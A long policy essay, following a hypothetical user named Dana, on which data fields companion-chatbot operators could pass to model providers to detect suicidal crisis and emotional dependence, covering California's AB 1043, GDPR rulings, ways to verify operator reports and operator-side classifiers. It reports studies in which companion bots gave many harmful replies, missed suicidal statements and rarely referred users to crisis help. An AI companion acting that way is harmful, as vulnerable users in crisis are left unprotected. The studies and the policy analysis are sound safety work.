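- The operator already holds it.
- It reveals little else about the user.
- The provider can act on it.

The name of Dana's employer fails because the provider could do nothing useful with it. A weekly loneliness questionnaire might be very informative, but the operator doesn't have one, and making every user fill one in would create a new sensitive record.

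This test and the fields derived from it below are a proposal, not an existing standard. Part of the set is already in use, as OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but doesn't require them. Other fields have counterparts in app stores, online advertising and ChatGPT.

### Age signals in California

California's AB 1043, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a standard way to pass on a user's age. CalMatters' *AB 1043* (2025) gives the law as first enacted, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) gives the amended text that the governor signed in September 2026.

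When an adult sets up a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of its main user. It converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. An app must request the bracket when someone downloads and launches it. The developer never receives the birth date from this system, but the law treats the developer as knowing the user's age bracket, even if the developer ignores it.

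AB 1043 doesn't require the operating system's supplier to verify the adult's answer, according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, so the age bracket is only as accurate as that answer. The digital-rights group EFF considers the law unconstitutional and objects that it would block young people from lawful speech.

As designed, the signal reveals little. An app that needs to know whether someone is a child gets only an age bracket, and the developer may share it with a third party only for a purpose the law requires.

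That ban also makes it harder for an operator to tell a model provider the user's age, because AB 1043 doesn't require the provider to monitor for safety. The law doesn't define "third party", so an operator could argue that a company processing text on its behalf isn't one. If that argument failed, the operator could face a civil penalty of up to $7,500 per affected child for an intentional violation.

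The provider can't get around the ban by requesting the signal directly from the operating system. The law's definition of an application excludes software components that consumers can't get as a stand-alone app, such as a model behind an API. The law also forbids anyone from requesting a signal unless a law requires them to.

An operator could instead send the age users declare when they sign up. But AB 1043 makes the signal the main indicator of a user's age, so an operator that follows the law will usually treat users according to their bracket. It might then find it hard to show that the age it sent came from sign-up and not from the signal. A legislature that wanted model providers to know which users are children would do better to explicitly permit operators to tell them.

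### Flags in advertising and age prediction in ChatGPT

Online advertising has long used an even simpler signal. When an app offers ad space in an automated auction, its request can include a field named `coppa`, after the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. A value of 1 means the Act applies, typically because the app is directed at children. OpenRTB, the specification that defines the field, recommends removing the user's identifiers and precise location from requests with that value.

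The flag mostly describes the app, so it reveals little about any one child, and it leads companies to share less about that child. A flag for child users of companion apps could work the same way if it also shortened how long the provider stored their conversations.

OpenAI uses richer information in its own product. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, based on how long the account has existed, the times of day when its user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the safer settings for teenagers. An adult given these settings by mistake can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-verification company.

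A companion app's operator holds all of this information. OpenAI evidently finds account-level behaviour useful, though the announcement gives no accuracy figures and covers only ChatGPT's consumer plans. The announcement also shows how much such data can reveal. If an operator sent Dana's exact daily use to help the provider look for dependence, the provider could also use those numbers to guess her age or whether she works shifts.

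### Ten fields against the test

The table applies the four conditions to ten candidate fields. "All apps" means every app in which individuals talk to the model.

| Field | Restores a missing signal | Operator holds it | Reveals little else | Provider can act on it | Required of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App category | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes | All apps |
| Identifier for the user within one app | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | All apps |
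| Operator contact for urgent alerts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All apps |
| Age band | Usually | Mostly as declared by the user | Yes | Yes | Companion apps |
| Region, for crisis lines | Usually | Yes | Usually | Yes | Companion apps |
| Time since first use, in bands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Together with usage | Companion apps |
| Messages per day, in bands | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Companion apps |
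| History cut or summarised | Yes | Yes | Yes | To some extent | Companion apps |
| Time since the last crisis the operator detected | Yes | Often | No | Yes | Nobody |
| Role-play flag | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Partly | Nobody |

### Fields for all apps

The app category changes how a provider should interpret everything else. Pet names, for example, are ordinary in a romance app but unusual in a homework helper. The system prompt often shows the category, but not always. A category field could have identified the FoloToy bear to OpenAI's classifiers as a children's toy.

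An operator could register its category once, along with its API key. If it runs several apps under one key, or sends its requests through a gateway, it would have to include the category with each request.

An identifier lets the provider combine repeated alerts about one person, which matters in any app where someone might disclose suicidal thoughts. Identifiers also have uses beyond crises, and OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends them to developers dealing with child sexual abuse material.

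The identifier should be a separate random string for each user of each app, which Vercel accepts just as it accepts a hash. A random string avoids the weaknesses of a hashed email address described earlier.

The contact for urgent alerts reveals nothing about users. Without it, the provider might recognise Dana's message at 1:10 a.m. but have nowhere to send a warning. OpenAI's *Safety checks* already tells operators how to route notices about a flagged identifier to their investigation or support team. A crisis alert could take the same route. For a small operator, the contact could be an automated system.

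### Fields for companion apps

A provider needs only three values for age: under 18, 18 or over, and unknown. ChatGPT applies its extra protections to everyone it believes to be under 18, so AB 1043's narrower age brackets would add little. A separate bracket for children under 13 isn't needed either, because OpenAI already requires zero data retention (ZDR) for these children's personal data. When a user's age is unknown, a provider could apply the safer settings, as ChatGPT does.

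The region lets the model name a helpline that Dana can call. Her operator probably knows her country from the app store. The 988 crisis line serves the whole United States, so the operator doesn't need to name her state. But "US" doesn't reveal her time zone, so the provider still can't be sure which of her sessions took place at night.

Time since first use and messages per day would help a provider choose whose recent messages to check for dependence, though the two figures can't establish it. They could also reveal a problem with the app. If a large share of an app's users tripled their use within three months, the provider could examine whether the persona pressed them to stay.

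The operator should send the user's average number of messages per day, in bands, for their first week and for the last seven days. The provider can then see a change without keeping a record of the first week. Other kinds of app shouldn't have to send these fields, because a rise in someone's use of a coding assistant, for example, probably reflects their work.

The flag for a shortened history reveals almost nothing private, but it's less informative than it seems. Dana's 20-message history was full after her first ten messages and Theo's ten replies, so the flag would have come on during day 1 and stayed on since.

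It becomes more useful if it also describes the summary. If the provider knows that the operator wrote the summary only to keep Theo in character, it shouldn't be reassured when the summary doesn't mention suicide. The omission would be more reassuring if the operator wrote the summary to preserve safety information.

### Two fields that fail

Many self-harm alerts on companion apps come from fiction, but requiring operators to flag role-play would probably add little, because the operator rarely knows more than the provider about when a conversation is fictional. Dana and Theo move in and out of their ship story within a few messages, and Dana doesn't press a button each time they switch. The provider can already tell from the app category and the persona that fiction is likely.

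The flag could also do harm by leading a provider to discount the one message that mattered, Dana's "Tell the crew I won't be aboard tomorrow." An app with a separate story mode could offer a more reliable flag, but someone can express real despair in story mode too.

The time since the last detected crisis is harder to leave out, because it would tell the provider about the disclosure on day 41, the most important fact missing from Dana's request. The provider could then read "sleep well" more carefully. Operators still shouldn't be required to pass this time on, because it would reveal too much (privacy is discussed more fully below) and would be wrong too often.

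### The fields in Dana's case

On day 90, Dana's operator would send or have registered the following:

```json
{
  "registered_once": {
    "app_category": "companion",
    "alert_contact": "contact_0173"
  },
  "sent_with_requests": {
    "user_id": "q7Zt4mXw91",
    "age": "18_or_over",
    "region": "US",
    "first_use": "61_to_180_days_ago",
    "messages_per_day": {
      "first_week": "20_to_49",
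      "last_7_days": "100_to_199"
    },
    "history": "cut",
    "summary": "continuity_only"
  }
}
```

The provider's systems can read this object without passing all of it to the model. Theo needs Dana's region to suggest a helpline, and may need to know that she is an adult, but he doesn't need her message counts.

Dana averaged 44 messages a day in her first week and 156 in the last seven days, about three and a half times as many. The provider can tell from the bands only that her use has at least doubled, because it might have risen from 49 to 100.

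| What the provider was missing | With the fields |
|---|---|
| That her requests come from one person | Recovered for as long as the identifier stays the same |
| The length of the relationship | Recovered, roughly |
| The rise in her messages | Recovered, roughly |
| A helpline she can use | Recovered |
| Someone to alert | Recovered |
| Her late nights | Partly; her time zone is still uncertain |
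| Suicidal thoughts on day 41 | Hidden |
| Remarks about the wedding, loss of contact with Priya, trouble with eating | Hidden, except for traces in the summary |
| Her use of any other companion app | Hidden |
| Whether she could cut back if she wanted to | Hidden |

The fields help most when Dana writes something alarming. If she tells Theo that she wants to die, the model can give her the right crisis line number, and the provider can send the operator a single alert with the request number.

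They help much less with "Thank you for everything, sleep well". The provider would know that a long-standing, heavy user is saying goodnight and that most of her history is missing. If 5 percent of the app's 100,000 weekly users had the same combination of bands, 5,000 people would fit that description, and most of them would just be going to bed.

### Is the identifier personal data?

If Dana lived in the European Union, its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply to any of these fields that counted as personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Replacing her name with a code makes the data pseudonymous. In September 2025, the EU's highest court decided *EDPS v SRB*, which concerned whether the code is still personal data for a company that can't look up her name.

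The case began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them about this, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed. A lower court then annulled the supervisor's decision.

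The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) summarises the judgment on appeal, which set aside the lower court's ruling. The court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to its author. It also held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone, because the recipient may have no realistic way to identify the person. But the duty to inform people about recipients depends on what the collecting organisation knows at the time of collection. The SRB knew who had written the comments, so it had to tell those people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

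The ruling interpreted the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. Under the same reasoning, the operator of Theo's app would have to tell Dana that her data goes to a model provider, even if the provider knew her only as q7Zt4mXw91.

Whether that string is personal data for the provider depends partly on the provider's role. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of EU data-protection authorities, contrasts two examples. In one, a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on its behalf. The records are personal data for the agency because the retailer can identify the customers. In the other, a hospital sends coded patient records to a research institute that decides for itself what to do with them. Whether those records are personal data for the institute depends on whether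 it could identify the patients.

When a provider generates Theo's replies on the operator's instructions, it is in a position like the agency's, and Dana's data is personal data for both companies. If the provider also searches the traffic for signs of distress under its own safety policy, it may, like the institute, be deciding the purpose itself.

Even then, the provider would probably be handling personal data. In their analysis of the draft, the lawyers Fritz and Pfleger (2026) explain that a person can count as identified without a name if someone can persistently recognise them and treat them differently. Their example is an advertising company that recognises the same user across websites. A safety identifier is similar, since it exists to let the provider tell Dana apart from other users. The personal details in her memory summary make her even easier to identify.

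The other fields would be personal data if the identifier is. In a 2024 case about the advertising association IAB Europe, the same court held that a string of characters recording someone's privacy preferences can be personal data when a company can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. A usage band attached to the identifier q7Zt4mXw91 is a similar record.

Passing the data on could make Dana easier to identify. Under the 2025 judgment, quoted in PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers*, a person counts as identifiable for an onward transfer if the next recipient may have reasonable means of working out who they are. A provider that gave Dana's identifier to the police couldn't treat it as anonymous, because the police could ask the operator for her name.

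The GDPR may change. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position for simplifying it, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the text would keep the definition of personal data and add an article reflecting the court's ruling on pseudonymous data. But critics cited in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* say it would narrow the definition, so that user IDs would regularly fall outside the GDPR. The European Parliament has yet to adopt its own position, and EU leaders hope to complete the wider set of reforms by the end of 2027.

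The dispute may matter less for companion apps than for advertisers, because even if q7Zt4mXw91 alone were no longer personal data, the model provider would still receive it with a note about Dana and her sister Lena.

None of this prohibits operators from sending the fields, but they and the provider would need a legal basis, would have to limit the data to what the purpose requires, and could not keep it indefinitely.

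### A crisis flag as health data

The GDPR gives stronger protection to data about health, including mental health. A field showing that Dana had a suicidal crisis 49 days ago would almost certainly count as health data, even if it came from an automated classifier and nobody had confirmed it. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the EU court held that customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even though the customers might have been buying them for someone else.

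Companies may process health data only under certain exceptions. One is explicit consent, which Dana could give, but a field that depended on consent wouldn't cover everyone. Another allows processing to protect someone's life, but it applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and Dana can answer a question from the app. A legislature could create a specific legal basis in the public interest, with safeguards, but a provider can't create one in its terms of service.

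Most of the flags would also be wrong. In the earlier calculation, an app's classifier correctly flagged 135 at-risk users a week and wrongly flagged about 1,000 others. A crisis flag would have to last at least seven weeks to help Dana on day 90. If the app wrongly flagged different people each week, about 7,000 of its 100,000 users would by then have a false record of a recent suicidal crisis, and at most 945 would have a true one. Human review could remove many of the false records if the operator had enough staff.

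The operator can use what it knows about day 41 without sending a standard flag. It could instruct the model to ask how the user is after any unusual farewell. If it gave this instruction for every user, the instruction would reveal nothing about Dana. With her consent, it could also include a safety summary like the one in the earlier example. The summary would be as sensitive as a flag, but it could also record details and doubts.

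### Would people stop confiding in their companions?

Detecting a crisis in text depends on people being willing to write about it. Some people, like Django Ellenhorn, already disguise their reasons for asking. If Dana learned that Theo's app reports her crises to another company, she might say she was tired instead of describing the crisis.

Even a small loss of candour could outweigh the benefit. If extra fields raised a classifier's sensitivity from 90 to 95 percent, it would find about 143 of the app's 150 at-risk users instead of 135. But if one in ten of those users stopped disclosing anything, it would find only about 128. The gain would disappear if slightly more than 5 percent stopped. People who stopped confiding would also get less help from the operator's own system and from the companion's replies.

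These numbers are only an illustration, but they support leaving out the crisis field. The app has to tell users who receives their data, and they would probably be more willing to accept that the model's supplier learns roughly how much they use the app than that it learns when they were last suicidal. With the proposed fields, nothing Dana tells Theo about her feelings would change what her operator sends.

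The provider still receives the conversation itself. A user who is alarmed to learn this may stop confiding in the app, and leaving out the crisis field wouldn't reassure them.

### What a rotating identifier costs

An identifier that never changes lets a provider build a record of Dana for as long as she uses the app. The operator could limit this by giving her a new random string at regular intervals. OpenAI asks for a stable identifier in its guidance, so the operator would need the provider's agreement to do this.

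Changing identifiers often would make dependence harder to detect. The table shows what a provider could calculate on day 90 if it keeps daily message counts but receives no usage bands, and if the current identifier expires at the end of that day.

| New identifier | Days it can link | Change in Dana's daily messages |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 | From 44 to 156, or 3.5 times as many |
| Every 30 days | 30 | From 125 to 156, up 25% |
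| Every 7 days | 7 | From 152 to 160, up 5% |
| Every day | 1 | None visible |

The first two rows compare average use in the first and last seven days, and the third compares the first and last day. Within a single week, a provider couldn't tell a 5 percent increase from the ordinary difference between a workday and a weekend. Even with a 30-day identifier, the provider would lose most of the user's history each time the identifier changed, so on day 62 it could link only two days of use.

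The operator's usage bands make up for much of this loss. On day 62 or day 90, they would still show that Dana writes far more than she did in her first week, without the provider having to link her old and new identifiers.

But the bands can't replace what the provider had learned from her messages. OpenAI could follow ChatGPT's heaviest voice users for three months. With a 30-day identifier, a provider could compare Dana's classifier results only within each 30-day period. If she had gone from mentioning Priya every week to calling Theo the only one she could talk to, her earlier and later messages might fall under different identifiers. Rotating the identifier every 90 days would preserve more of that pattern but also let the provider keep a longer record of her.

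As a compromise, the identifier could change every 30 days, in line with OpenAI's default storage period. That would leave enough time to combine repeated alerts and notice a sudden change, and the bands would show the longer trend.

Rotation would also interfere with the blocks that OpenAI uses against people seeking dangerous information, because a blocked user would get a new identifier within a month. The operator could prevent this by keeping its own list of blocked accounts and not issuing them new identifiers.

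### Limits on storage and use

Changing the identifier does little to protect Dana if the provider can link her requests another way. A provider that stored the text could match the last request under the old identifier to the first request under the new one, because their text overlaps. Her name in the summary would make this easier. Rotation therefore works best with ZDR, when the provider keeps only counts and labels. If the provider stores the text, the operator has to rely on a rule against matching it.

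The additional fields could also link her old identifier to her new one. If the operator sent the exact number of days since first use, someone on day 90 under the old identifier would appear on day 91 under the new one. In an app with few new users each day, that might be enough to match the two. Sending bands instead of exact numbers makes this harder because many people fall in the same band.

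The number of people who share a combination of bands depends on the size of the app and the country. Four bands for time since first use, five for messages in the first week, five for messages in the last week and two for known age make 200 possible combinations. If the app's 100,000 weekly users all lived in one country and were spread evenly, 500 people would share each combination. Real users wouldn't be spread evenly. If the app had only 50 users in Iceland, many of them would each be the only user there with their combination. The EDPB's draft treats such unique records as a warning that someone might be identifiable.

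The provider can reduce this risk by deleting what it no longer needs. It can use Dana's region to select a helpline, and her age band to choose safeguards for a reply, without storing either with her identifier. It should replace her usage bands when new ones arrive and delete the remaining fields when the identifier expires.

The rules should also state what the provider may use the fields for. AB 1043 limits how much information a developer can request and whom it can share the signal with, and a requirement for companion apps could do the same. The provider could use Dana's usage bands to decide whether to check her messages for signs of dependence, but not for training, advertising, setting prices or estimating her age.

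A written limit wouldn't make the data anonymous. Fritz and Pfleger note that companies can amend, ignore or breach a contract, and that it generally binds only those who signed it. Dana isn't a party to the contract between her operator and the provider, so she might have no direct way to enforce it. A legislature that required operators to send the fields could also put the limits into law and give users the right to complain when a provider breaks them.

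## Can operators be made to pass on accurate information?

The proposed fields help Dana only if her operator fills them in correctly. If it reported that she had sent 20 to 49 messages a day in the past week when she had averaged 156, the provider would have little reason to check her conversations for dependence. The false report could result from a bug, a careless default or an attempt to make the app look safer.

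Nobody seems to have published a test of how accurately companion apps fill in such fields. The closest evidence comes from video labels on YouTube, unofficial resellers of API access and researchers who posed as users of companion and mental-health apps.

### What the operator stands to gain and lose

The main reason providers give operators for sending user identifiers is to keep the whole app from losing access because of one user's misuse. This matters little to a companion app, because few of its users discuss hacking or dangerous biology and chemistry with it. OpenAI also tells developers that identifiers let it give them more useful feedback about violations.

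Accurate data also creates a record of what the operator knew. Adam Raine's parents based part of their case on OpenAI's own self-harm flags, and a lawyer for Theo's app might worry that a family could use the usage bands in the same way. But the bands add little to the operator's full log, which shows the same rise in far more detail and which a court could order it to hand over. The worry is more serious when the operator has to make a separate assessment, such as whether a user is in crisis. For example, Adam's Law requires an operator to act once it determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide, so the operator might prefer not to investigate closely.

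Supplying the fields adds little direct cost, since the operator already holds the data. But someone still has to write and maintain the code, update the privacy notice and answer the provider's alerts, which is harder for a company with seven employees.

Operators might also fear that a provider would restrict their most engaged users. How much they would lose depends on how they charge. If Dana pays a flat monthly fee, her operator pays for 160 replies a day but earns no more from her than from someone who sends ten messages. The operator would save money if she wrote less, as long as she kept subscribing. An app that sells messages in packs or shows advertisements would lose income if its users wrote less.

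The provider also has a conflict of interest. It earns money from every request, so it might be reluctant to question a large customer whose numbers look wrong.

A provider could improve these incentives by penalising operators for reporting false data but not for alarming data. If it promised that no app would lose access just because many of its users were in distress, the operator of an app for bereaved people would have less reason to hide how its users were doing.

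### What a provider can check

A provider can test much of what an operator sends without learning who anyone is:

| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count identifiers and compare them with traffic | One identifier for the whole app, or a new one for every session | Stable identifiers attached to the wrong people |
| Compare usage bands with traffic | Bands that don't fit the number of requests | Use before the current identifier began |
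| Compare age groups across similar apps | An app that reports suspiciously few children | Children who claim to be adults |
| Open test accounts | Wrong values for a user whose details the provider knows | Errors that affect only some users |
| Audit the operator's records | Differences between what the operator knows and what it sends | Changes after the audit, and facts nobody recorded |

The usage band is the easiest field to check. Dana sent 1,092 messages in the last seven days, so her identifier should be on roughly that many requests. If her band is 20 to 49 messages a day, either the band or the identifier is wrong. The provider would have to allow for innocent differences, because rewritten replies add requests and a gateway may have sent some of her messages to another company. A mismatch for one person therefore means little, but the same mismatch for thousands of users would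 justify asking the operator about it.

Identifier counts can also be ambiguous. If an app creates a new identifier for every session, almost no identifiers will appear on more than one day. This may be a fault, or the app may not have accounts. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* examined 15 companion chatbots, seven of which did not require users to sign in.

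Age is harder to check. If the operator of an app with cartoon characters reports that 99.9 percent of its users are adults, while similar apps report 85 percent, the provider has good reason to ask how the operator knows. But most services rely on the age users declare. If children lie at about the same rate everywhere, every app will report a share of adults that is plausible but too high. The provider could also estimate the share of children by using a model to find mentions of school or parents in a random sample of conversations. This would give a rough estimate for the whole app, and the provider would have to read conversations for a new purpose.

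If a provider applied safer settings to users of unknown age, an operator could avoid those settings by reporting the users as adults. The provider would therefore need to check the age field more carefully than any other.

Test accounts are the strongest check a provider can make on its own, because it knows what the operator should report about them. It could open an account as a 15-year-old in Canada, send 30 messages a day and include an unusual phrase to find those requests in its traffic. It could then see whether the operator reported the right age group, country and usage.

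A provider with only a few test accounts would still miss many errors. If the operator sent wrong values for a random 5 percent of its users, 20 test accounts would all look correct about 36 percent of the time. With 60 accounts, the chance of missing the problem would fall below 5 percent. Some errors appear only in long relationships, so the provider would have to keep accounts active for months. An operator that recognised the test accounts could also treat them differently from real users.

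*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) shows how such testing can work at scale. The researchers tested Replika with nine simulated users, automating the conversations through a web browser because most companion apps offer no API. Because an app may respond differently to a new account, each simulated user had 40 ordinary exchanges about childhood, work and friends before the researchers introduced risky subjects. They were testing Replika's replies, but a provider could use the same method to test what an operator sends with each message.

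An auditor with access to the operator's database could compare a sample of user records with the fields the provider received, to check whether the operator reported someone as an adult when it knew they were 15. Adam's Law already requires independent audits of operators that admit children, so a provider could ask for a copy of the results instead of commissioning its own audit. However, an operator's reporting could change soon after an audit. Liao and colleagues note that companion apps and the models behind them also change, without public version numbers.

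### Disney's labels on YouTube

YouTube has relied on uploaders in a similar way since a 2019 settlement with the FTC. They must say whether each video is "Made for Kids". When a video has this label, YouTube turns off comments and personalised advertising and collects no personal information from viewers.

In September 2025, Disney agreed to pay $10 million to settle allegations that it had failed to label some YouTube videos as made for kids. According to the FTC, Disney set the label for whole channels and did not change it for individual videos. Many children's videos were on channels marked as not made for kids, so YouTube collected data from viewers under 13 and used it for targeted advertising. Disney received a share of the advertising revenue. The FTC announced that a federal judge later approved the settlement.

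The case suggests that a check may not be enough to change an operator's behaviour. In mid-2020, YouTube told Disney that it had corrected the labels on more than 300 videos, including some with material from *Toy Story* and *Frozen*. The FTC alleged that Disney kept labelling by channel. The penalty came five years later, when the FTC enforced a children's privacy law.

It also shows how a convenient default can mislabel many videos without anyone entering a false value for any one of them. A companion operator could do the same by setting every user to "18 or over" because its terms exclude children. A provider could reduce this risk by making "unknown" the default and asking each operator where its age data comes from.

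The comparison has limits. YouTube could watch the videos to find mistakes, but a model provider can't look at Dana to see how old she is. Disney also had a well-known name and plenty of money, which made it easier to punish than an app with seven employees.

The settlement requires Disney to review its videos, but Disney can stop if YouTube adopts technology that determines the age or age group of all its users. The FTC evidently considers labels from uploaders a temporary solution. A model provider that took the same approach as YouTube would have to determine each end user's age itself, which would mean collecting much more information than the proposed age field contains.

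### Resellers that hide the operator

All of these checks depend on the provider knowing which company runs the app. In 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that use its API, but an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that these verify the organisation, not its individual users. An operator can avoid the identity checks by buying access from an unofficial reseller, which sends requests with its own key. The provider then sees the reseller as its customer and receives the operator's fields only if the reseller forwards them.

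*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such resellers through the code published with academic papers. People use them to avoid high prices or get around regional restrictions, although providers' terms prohibit resale. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. The study excluded gateways such as OpenRouter, which disclose where they send requests.

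The researchers also tested whether three of the resellers supplied the models they advertised. They asked each model a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 models they tested, 11 did not match the one advertised. For instance, two of the resellers advertised GPT-5, but the answers looked more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a trial with known models, the method was right 96 percent of the time, so a few of the results may be wrong.

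The study measured whether resellers were honest with customers, not what they pass on to providers. It mostly covered services used by researchers, and it doesn't show how many companion apps use resellers. But a reseller that misdescribes its own product is a poor choice for passing a child's age to OpenAI. If it secretly uses another company's model, OpenAI doesn't receive the conversation.

Zhang and colleagues also report that several resellers elsewhere in the market began to display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, and they describe compliance claims in this market as unverifiable. A similar badge on a companion app would be useful only if the provider could contact the auditor and read the findings.

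### Would strict rules drive operators to other models?

If OpenAI required the fields and a competitor did not, an operator could move to the competitor. It could also run an open-weight model on its own servers, and then no model provider would see its users' messages. Either move might leave users with less protection.

Open-weight models are good enough that operators could realistically switch to them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter traffic from May to September 2025, when open models reached about 90 percent of the performance of closed ones and cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86. Closed models still processed about 80 percent of the text. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US companies had 23 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, though their total use had kept growing.

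The drop from 80 to 23 percent exaggerates the change, since the first figure includes closed models from every company and the second includes only those from four. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to switch models. Still, a companion app may need the best model less than a law firm does. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that open models had become leaders in two areas, creative role-play and programming.

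Some people already choose open models to avoid safety rules. In *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), members of an online community for people who run their own models complained about "paternalistic" filters and praised "uncensored" versions, including for erotic role-play. They also complained that open models were difficult to install and weaker in some languages. Unlike these individuals, a company has to consider app stores, payment firms and lawsuits.

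Companion products do change models, as FoloToy's bear did after OpenAI suspended the company. But that doesn't show that an operator would leave a provider over a few extra data fields.

An operator would also have reasons to stay. A new model might change how Theo talks, and Dana might feel that he had become someone else. Tolan kept more of its users after moving to GPT-5.1, and a gain like that is probably worth far more to a business than the fields would cost. Stricter demands, such as Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, could make leaving worthwhile.

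The objection is therefore strong against expensive or intrusive demands, but weaker against a short list of bands and codes. The operators with the most to hide are probably the most likely to leave. Their departure would make the provider's remaining customers safer, but it wouldn't help the users who left with them.

Only a rule that applies to operators regardless of their model would remove the advantage of switching models. The developer of an open-weight model could write a similar condition into its licence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that Meta's Llama models already have restrictive licence terms. But the developer would receive no traffic to check the operator's information against. A regulator could inspect the operator's records, whichever model the app used.

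### Letting the operator detect the risk

The main alternative is for the operator to check for signs of crisis and dependence itself and report only the results to the provider. The operator has Dana's full log, so it can connect "sleep well" on day 90 with her disclosure on day 41, and it can contact her. The provider would need to learn very little about her, or nothing if the operator reported only weekly totals.

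Operators no longer need to build their own detection system from scratch. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that classify text according to a written policy. The operator supplies the policy and a message or a whole chat, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. Dana's operator could write a policy that flags unusual farewells from anyone who has mentioned suicide in the past 90 days, and could change it without retraining the model. Because the operator can run the model on its own servers, OpenAI doesn't have to receive the conversation or the verdict.

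OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the new models, which are also slow and expensive to run on every message. For self-harm, OpenAI's own systems first use a small, fast classifier to pick out relevant content, then have a reasoning model review it. In the earlier example, the classifier would flag about 1,130 of the app's 100,000 weekly users, and the reasoning model would have to review only their conversations.

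The published scores are weak evidence of how well this would work for a companion app. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model was 46.3 percent accurate on an OpenAI test, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT-5. The test applied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right, so accuracy on a single policy is presumably higher. It did not measure how well the model finds suicidal users in months of chat.

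The ready-made policies also leave gaps. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced six policies for use with these models, covering graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. None is specifically about suicide or emotional dependence, and OpenAI calls them a starting point that developers should extend. One of its advisers, everyone.ai, has separately written a policy on exclusivity and overreliance, which is closer to what an operator would need to detect dependence.

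### How well do companion apps detect crises now?

The available tests give little reason to trust every operator to detect a crisis. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, only seven of the 15 companion chatbots had a content policy on self-harm, compared with all ten general assistants. Operators without a policy have probably given the problem less thought, though having one doesn't prove that an app can recognise a crisis.

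In Liao and colleagues' simulated crises, Character.AI's personas and Replika fully recognised the risk in 44 to 58 percent of conversations. These companions scored 5.4 percent on the researchers' measure of crisis referrals, compared with 82.9 percent for general chatbots. They also averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general chatbots.

Juneja and Lomidze judged 15.2 percent of Replika's replies harmful. The rate was 62.5 percent when simulated users with eating disorders described ways of making up for what they had eaten. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* reports another small test, in which all ten bots responded to explicit talk of suicide or violence. But when a girl with depression said she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", both companion bots among them missed what she meant.

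These tests measured what the companion said, which may differ from what the operator detected. An app could flag a conversation for its staff while the companion kept chatting, and a transcript might not show a helpline that appeared in a separate window. However, a flag that only staff could see would have made no difference to the simulated user.

Better detection is possible when people are ready to act on it. For Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, researchers tested five mental-health apps in more than 3,100 exchanges in early 2026. When they simulated crises on two apps that schools provide, someone phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Yet one of those apps, Alongside, labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", which a school counsellor could easily have overlooked. Neither is a companion app, and both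 have school and family contacts that Theo's operator lacks.

The assessment also shows that outside checks can be cut short. Two of the five apps, Earkick and Youper, which together had reported more than 3 million users, disappeared from app stores during the testing period. A provider that relied on such an operator for all detection could lose its only source of information without warning.

### What should the operator report?

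An operator that detects risk itself could tell the provider about each user or only give totals:

| | Proposed fields | Result for each user | Weekly totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider learns about Dana | Roughly how much she uses the app, her age group and country | That the operator considers her at risk | Nothing |
| Can her disclosure on day 41 count? | No | Yes | Yes, in the operator's own assessment |
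| Who could respond to the result? | The provider and the operator | The provider and the operator | The operator |
| How could the provider check it? | Compare it with traffic, or use test accounts | Use test accounts, or ask for an audit | Compare it with its own count of flags, or ask for an audit |

Reporting a result for each user has the same problems as the crisis field rejected earlier. Weekly totals avoid them, but a single number would be as hard to interpret as the yearly referral counts that SB 243 requires.

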